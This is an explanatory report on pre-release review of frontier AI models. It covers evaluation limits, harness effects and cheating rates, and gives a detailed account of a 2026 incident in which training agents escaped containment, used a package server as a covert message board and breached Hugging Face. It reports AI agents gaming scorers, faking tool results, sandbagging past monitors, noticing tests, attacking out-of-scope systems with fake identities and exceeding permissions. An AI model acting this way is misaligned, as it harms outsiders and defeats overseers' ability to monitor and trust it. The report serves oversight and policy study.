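# What pre-release review of frontier AI should cover: development, containment, monitoring and incident disclosure as well as test scores

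## What is pre-release review, and what does it usually examine?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Before a company offers one to customers, its own staff test it, and outside organisations sometimes do too. Pre-release review means any examination of a model, or of how its developer builds and guards it, before the developer offers the model outside the company.

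Pre-release review consists mostly of tests in which evaluators give the model questions or tasks and score the results. The developer then reports the findings in a system card, a document published with the new model that describes its tests, safeguards and risks. Tests timed to the release may come too late, because a model can do harm before customers have it. In 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as IBTimes UK recounted in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous…*. This risk is why people dispute whether review should also cover how a company trains, tests and uses a model before anyone else has it.

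### One model, from training to release

Training starts with a very large body of text, which the model learns to predict. Next comes reinforcement learning, where the developer sets the model tasks and adjusts it towards whatever earns a good score. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. In much of the reinforcement learning, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line or a browser to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is the harness, which some evaluators call scaffolding. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else.

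Companies differ in how closed their sandboxes are. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarised OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. According to that summary, OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and surrounds the model with layers of sandboxes with narrow permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries.

Outsiders have usually seen very little of a model's training, though the developer can see all of it. In a partial exception, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four contracted evaluators that study AI models for safety problems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with researchers and engineers,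 according to OpenAI's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's two assessments concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it selects the employees Apollo may question, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

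The heavier testing begins once a model is near-final. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do much of it in-house, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. Government institutes also take part at this stage, under voluntary agreements. The main institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

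*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before AISI took its present name in February 2025, describes the institute's early practice of testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks. If a model shows a large jump in capability, experts may probe it for several weeks.

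*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs but could not see the model's internals. A few government collaborations had also tried giving evaluators access to the model's written reasoning and to internal documents.

Developers can deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before those tests finish. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, surveyed developers, one answered that its external safety tests ended only after broad internal deployment. Another had completed some categories beforehand, including tests of cyber-offence. The model also gains access to more systems at this stage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect an internal model to the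 wider internet and to the company's Slack workspace, code and internal infrastructure. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK.

The natural evidence about a model's internal use is the developer's record of what the model did. In a later questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they log all inputs and outputs from internal use and keep them for at least 30 days. Without such logs, an outside reviewer would have little to examine, regardless of what the contract with the developer promised.

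After external release, access widens to customers, academics and anyone with an account, who get the finished product and the system card. Researchers in New York's state testing programme, launched in November 2026, have much the same access because they can study only what companies disclose publicly, a gap Engadget points out in *New York will independently test AI models*.

An auditor could be involved at any of these stages, but would do a different job from an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They define a frontier AI audit as one that does both, assesses against stated standards, and draws on non-public material such as model internals, governance records and staff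 interviews. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### Four kinds of evidence

A model's capabilities are the easiest thing to test. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must find a marker hidden in a target computer system. Software can score these, because the agent either finds the marker or doesn't. Testing other capabilities requires people, as in uplift studies, where evaluators compare how well volunteers do a task with the model versus an ordinary internet search. In both cases, the harness (the tools and prompts around the model) matters a great deal, because a better one can draw out abilities that a bare model never displays.

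Review can also examine a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being asked. An agent that cannot honestly make a program pass a set of checks might report failure, or it might edit the checks. Two equally skilled agents could differ in which they do. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is largely about propensities. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to learn whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal deployment and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Detectability depends on OpenAI's monitoring as well as on the model.

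Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or running a classifier that blocks them. Testers usually check them by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get past them. Kumari describes researchers who try to overcome a refusal with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. For example, a tester who is refused help with a weapon might ask again as a novelist who needs a realistic scene. If the second request works, the safeguard is weak. Safeguards also affect capability tests, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. This is one reason to give outside evaluators a version with the safeguards removed.

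A reviewer needs documents, logs and interviews to learn how a company works, because prompting its model won't reveal this. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An auditor could check whether a past release followed this process, what the group recommended and whether leadership overruled it. Test scores can't replace this check, because a company that skips its own procedures can still produce a model with excellent scores.

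A safety case is an attempt to combine such evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a system card, which reports results, it has to show how the results support a conclusion, so a critic can look for the step that fails. A safety case for a training run might claim, with evidence for each point, that the agent cannot reach the internet, that monitoring would catch it if it did, and that staff could then stop it before it caused damage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests they are not yet a finished practice.

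### Five objects of review

Evidence also differs in its subject. A review can examine five things, which this report later uses to compare laws, government schemes and company frameworks.

| Object of review | What it covers | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its capabilities and tendencies, and the safeguards that go out with it | Can it break into a well-defended network? |
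| Development environment | The systems, permissions and procedures under which the company trains, tests and uses the model | Who may connect an unreleased agent to the company's code? |
| Containment | Technical limits on what the model can reach or change, such as sandboxes and restricted networks | Can an agent in training get onto the internet? |
| Monitoring | Watching the model's actions, outputs and written reasoning in order to detect and stop unwanted behaviour | How soon would anyone notice? |
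| Incident disclosure | What the developer tells others after harm or a near-miss, an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of harm | Would the company report an escape that did no damage? |

A good result in one area of a review can be mistaken for a good result in another. For example, IT之家 reports that OpenAI has a system that halts further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. That figure is useful for assessing the last step of monitoring, but it doesn't include how long a misbehaving agent would run before someone gave the command, which is probably more important.

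### A long list in 2023, a narrower practice

The subjects that a review might cover beyond test scores were all recognised before 2026. In October 2023, days before hosting an international AI safety summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an overview of nine processes that a developer's safety policy might contain. One of the nine was model evaluation and red teaming, and others included reporting to governments, security controls, monitoring for misuse, and audits of training data.

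Much of the detail concerned the period before release. Developers would assess risk before training began and explain to the authorities why the planned run was acceptable. They would test the model at checkpoints, prepare to pause training if it crossed a risk threshold without the agreed protections, and consider extra security even before using the model internally. They would report incidents and near-misses to government whether or not the system had been deployed. Containment got the least attention of the five objects of review. The security chapter dealt mainly with thieves, attackers and disloyal insiders, and had little on an AI agent escaping.

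The government presented all this as a set of options and mandated none of it. In the following years, practice developed mostly around model testing. AISI built its early programme around misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It tested models before and after deployment, but acknowledged that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals across the whole life cycle. Brundage and colleagues found that by December 2025, third-party assessments still focused heavily on technical systems, "often just models", and rarely on company practices or safety culture. The assessments also covered systems only at one point in time, as companies frequently updated them without giving assessors access to look again.

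Pre-release review probably focuses on test scores partly because testing is convenient. An evaluator can test a model through the same kind of connection customers use, repeat the test on a competitor's model and compare the results, without seeing anything the company considers secret. Inspecting a training environment has none of these advantages.

### What a review can lead to

After a review, a company may release the model as planned, fix problems first, or pause its use. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, during which staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations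 from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A review can also change nothing, and outsiders may never learn this because evaluators typically work under confidential contracts.

In that case the developer reviewed itself and could act on what it found. Most outside reviewers take part with the company's permission and cannot stop a release, because the company makes that decision. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. AISI judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, so even an institute with a legal veto would have struggled to decide when to use it.

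Outside reviewers can often publish their findings, within limits. Apollo plans two reports on its work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

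## What can a test score show about a model, and what can it not show?

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and it solves four. The developer concludes that the model is a poor hacker and releases it. The test showed only that one version of the model, with one set of tools and one budget, solved four of those particular tasks. Concluding that the model is a poor hacker requires further assumptions.

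*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. If it fails, the result is reassuring only if the evaluators thought of all the relevant threats, chose proxies that measure the danger, and drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart call this list incomplete, and the tests of 2026 suggest at least three more conditions: the tested version must be the one people will get, the model must behave the same when nobody is testing it, and it must not have cheated to get its score.

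These assumptions matter much more when a model fails at a dangerous task than when it succeeds. A model that breaks into a well-built test network by legitimate means can break into networks like that one, and a better harness could only make it more capable. If it fails, the failure shows that the model is safe only if every assumption holds. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore a strong reason to delay a release, while a low score is a much weaker reason to go ahead. Barnett and Thiergart would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but they object to using the results as an argument for safety.

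### Tasks that stand in for the danger

A proxy task supports a claim of safety only if a model that fails it must also fail at the dangerous task it stands for. An evaluator might test whether a model can exploit a flaw in a server, reasoning that a model without this skill couldn't break into a company. But a model that fails this test could still carry out a supply-chain attack, winning a programmer's trust under a false name and slipping malicious code into software the company installs. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify proxies for human misuse by consulting people who know how attackers work. They see no clear way to justify proxies for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes that no human has considered.

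More realistic tests narrow the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI did not plant a way in, as it had in its earlier networks. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the company's research systems. Of the three OpenAI models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

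This result is still hard to apply to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud identity services. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

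However, AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities, pointing out that better tools, bigger budgets or human help could improve them. "Minimum" seems slightly generous for the first stage of the attack, given the router mistake. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

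### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and people can solve every game. The benchmark doesn't measure anything dangerous, but it shows unusually clearly how much the harness matters. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

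The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models, and they affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol.

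Both scores are valid. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is the fairer basis for comparing them. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do with the tools its maker provides. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of this kind, which TNW itself had published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but a smaller one than the comparison suggested.

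If the games had tested a dangerous skill and the developer had promised extra safeguards for scores above 80%, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether Astra crossed that threshold. Computing budgets pose the same problem. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability and even how fast the frontier appears to move.

An evaluator can always try a better harness or a larger budget, so it is hard to know when to stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this is manageable for misuse, because testers can have advantages misusers lack, such as access to a version without safety training and permission to train it further. For harm a model might cause by itself, testers would need to get close to the true limit of its ability, and the model could underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra,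 when told to underperform, seemed able to do so without setting off monitors built to catch this.

Scores also describe only the version that was tested. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative" version of Astra, and outsiders have to trust that it was representative. The product may also change even if the model doesn't. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, then on 29 September added an appendix about dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. An always-on agent has more opportunities to do harm than one that finishes a task and waits, so a reviewer would want to know which of the original results still apply.

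### Three ways to count cheating

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

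METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts, and the time horizon depended heavily on the answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and all three have problems. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software work. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than a year of round-the-clock work.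 METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers and partly on Sol fitting the trend, which is one of the things an independent measurement is supposed to check.

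Models other than Sol also cheat. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, so marking down the strongest models wouldn't correct for cheating. AISI suspects that much of the difference comes from the details of training.

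Asking models whether they had cheated was an unreliable check. Their answers didn't consistently disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often contained no trace of it. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and has people read transcripts. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results.

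### With safeguards and without

Evaluators also have to choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer would get, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed the safeguards, and what it might do by itself if they failed. In some tests, AISI switches off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models can do under the conditions a capable attacker would have.

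Comparing a model's results with and without a safeguard shows how much the safeguard changes the model's behaviour. In tests described in its system card, OpenAI had its models work in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Sol produced harmful or unauthorised outcomes at a rate of 18.8%. With it, the rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

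With the policy on, the two models differ by only five percentage points. The results without it show that Sol depended heavily on the policy and Astra hardly at all. A business building its own product on Sol would therefore lose most of the protection if it left out the policy's instructions. OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in normal use.

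Safeguards also matter more as models improve. The security firm Irregular tested both models on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. So a classifier that fails once in a thousand requests is a bigger problem with Astra than with Sol.

### What a model does when it gets stuck

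Irregular's scores measure how well Astra attacks a target when told to, but not whether it would attack something it had no permission to touch. AISI built a test for that and published the results in September 2026.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. The agent received a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The network was simulated, and other language models wrote the responses to everything the agent did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake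 accounts disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

A behaviour test like this can also suggest what would prevent the problem. In many runs Astra asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated message told it to decide for itself. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. That should worry anyone planning to replace a human supervisor with automatic approvals.

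OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's post, included early results from the same evaluation, in which clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to go out of scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, and the two figures may reflect different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so it is safer not to combine them.

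OpenAI had its own test of whether models stay within scope, and it ranked Sol and Astra the other way round. The company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement gave 48% for Sol, so even one company's account of one test can yield two numbers.)

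Both results could be correct. Part of the gap in AISI's results may reflect skill, because a failed attempt to complete an attack wouldn't count towards the 29.2%. How well a model stays within limits probably also depends on the setting, and Astra probably learned to leave a suspicious internal server alone but not strangers' software. OpenAI cautioned that its result of zero covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. Even so, the card's opening summary describes Astra as better at "staying within its authorized scope", and a reader who stopped there would miss AISI's finding, which appears much further down.

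### Models that notice the test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only after realizing that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about real networks. But according to the system card, other companies' models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that after one of AISI's own tests affected real outsiders, AISI could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

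A model that detects signs of a test may behave well because it is likely being graded, or recklessly because its actions are unlikely to have real consequences. Its test results can therefore look better or worse than its behavior in real use.

Apollo Research measured how often Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported on, this happened in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

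One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary work. OpenAI took more than 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each up to the last step, and let Sol and Astra continue from there. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing the real one and Astra's simulated one, it chose Astra's 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

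That is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work, but it can't rule out that Astra suspected it was being tested and didn't write that down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could do far more than earlier models without writing any. If measured awareness fell in a future model, the model might be noticing fewer tests or just writing less about them.

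Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Three days with a model

To find cheating, or signs that a model has noticed it is being tested, reviewers have to read through what the model did, which takes time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of those days. In its early practice, AISI allowed up to two weeks for the automated tests alone.

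Modern agents also take longer to test. Help Net Security reported that the median run for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. An evaluator can run many copies at once, but three days would be too short to finish such a run, find a fault like the router mistake, fix it and run the test again.

Apollo's three days are one case and don't prove that testing periods are shrinking across the industry. But AISI warned in July that faster release cycles could push outside evaluators to work so quickly that thorough verification becomes difficult. Developers' own mistakes can also take time to surface. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. An outside evaluator with three days is likely to miss some errors of this kind.

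### Where scores earn their place

Scores have advantages over interviews and documents. Another evaluator can repeat a test, and running it on several models gives a comparison that no company could provide by describing its own procedures. Despite Zero Energy's flaws, Sol's repeated failures and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are hard to explain without a real gain in ability. A test result can also disprove a prediction, as this one did with a prediction AISI had made. The National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget.

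A company can also decide in advance what a result will trigger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule this out, so the company tightened controls on the model's internal use and paused work that didn't comply. Astra later built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. That result, with others, led OpenAI to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The capability tests changed how OpenAI handled the model months or weeks before any customer could have used it without restriction, although OpenAI still decided what counted as "many".

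Barnett and Thiergart want governments to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, with justifications for outside experts to review. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. They acknowledge that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about AI systems acting autonomously, so the rule, applied strictly, could halt much of frontier development whatever the tests found. People who think the danger is severe may welcome that, while others would see it as a reason to keep the publication requirement but let regulators decide how much doubt to accept.

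### What the finished model cannot reveal

A test of a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during training. Barnett and Thiergart note that some models may be unsafe even to create, because someone could steal them or they could escape containment. Developers try to detect the danger earlier by looking for precursor abilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear far enough ahead for someone to notice them and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two, or how large it will be.

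Reviewers can also learn little from scores about how a model came to behave as it does. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target its planted-answer test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra's score of zero is evidence that what it learned carried over to a new situation. Astra could also have scored zero if OpenAI had trained it on near-copies of the test, but that would be much less reassuring. A reviewer would need the training records to tell which had happened.

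A test score shows even less about containment, because outside evaluators generally run tests in their own environments. Irregular would have found the same hacking ability in Astra whether OpenAI had trained it behind several layers of isolation or with an open connection to the internet. OpenAI says it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors all of its tool use, with alerts to staff who can stop a workload. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model could not check whether those alerts reached anyone.

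A model that behaves well could produce the same test scores as one that hides its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected incidents internally and reported them, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It wrote that making sure training isn't producing models that hide their misbehaviour is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

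## What happened when models caused harm before release in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The agents were supposed to attack only the targets set up for them. The testers were measuring hacking ability, so they ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking requests.

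These cases have the fullest published accounts, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. According to Axios, a second testing firm announced further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models on the day AISI disclosed its own.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The behaviour behind the July break-in at Hugging Face first appeared in May, during training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, one that needed files from the internet that the agent had no permitted way to reach. The agent tried to get out through a package server, an internal service that supplied agents with software, and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes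 and added their own, so agents that were supposed to be working separately came to use the server as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. In late June, agents working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic knocked the server out on 4 July.

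This time, within two days, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and started a rebuilt server. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the first board or why it mattered.

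Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The company had repaired its server without changing the model. The internal research model behind most of the later attack had trained while the first board was running. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had probed the systems around them more often as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

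Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a program without access to the original, found a way to access and copy it, and earned credit for a correct answer. CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as of security.

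### Three days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

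Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where the agents had gained further access in the meantime. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July linked the activity to the breach. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model.

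GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but the internal model carried out most of it. OpenAI had never planned to release the internal model, so a review triggered by a product launch would never have examined it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR investigate part of the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they justified joining on the grounds that it would help the other agents on the board.

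Most of the agents looking for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents organised themselves to get around the problem. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A capability test that runs one agent at a time doesn't measure what agents can do as a group.

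OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. These agents had also worked out how to generate the secret markers that counted as correct answers, but they held back from submitting them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the markers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

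The agents' focus on the scorer also led them to tamper with evidence. METR found false tool results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it analysed. In these cases, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded results that the agents had already faked. The faking METR found was all small in scale, and setting it up left visible traces. But METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases, which matters because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

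METR's findings cover only part of what happened. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. So OpenAI is the only source for what went wrong in training, which is the information that matters most in deciding whether review should cover training.

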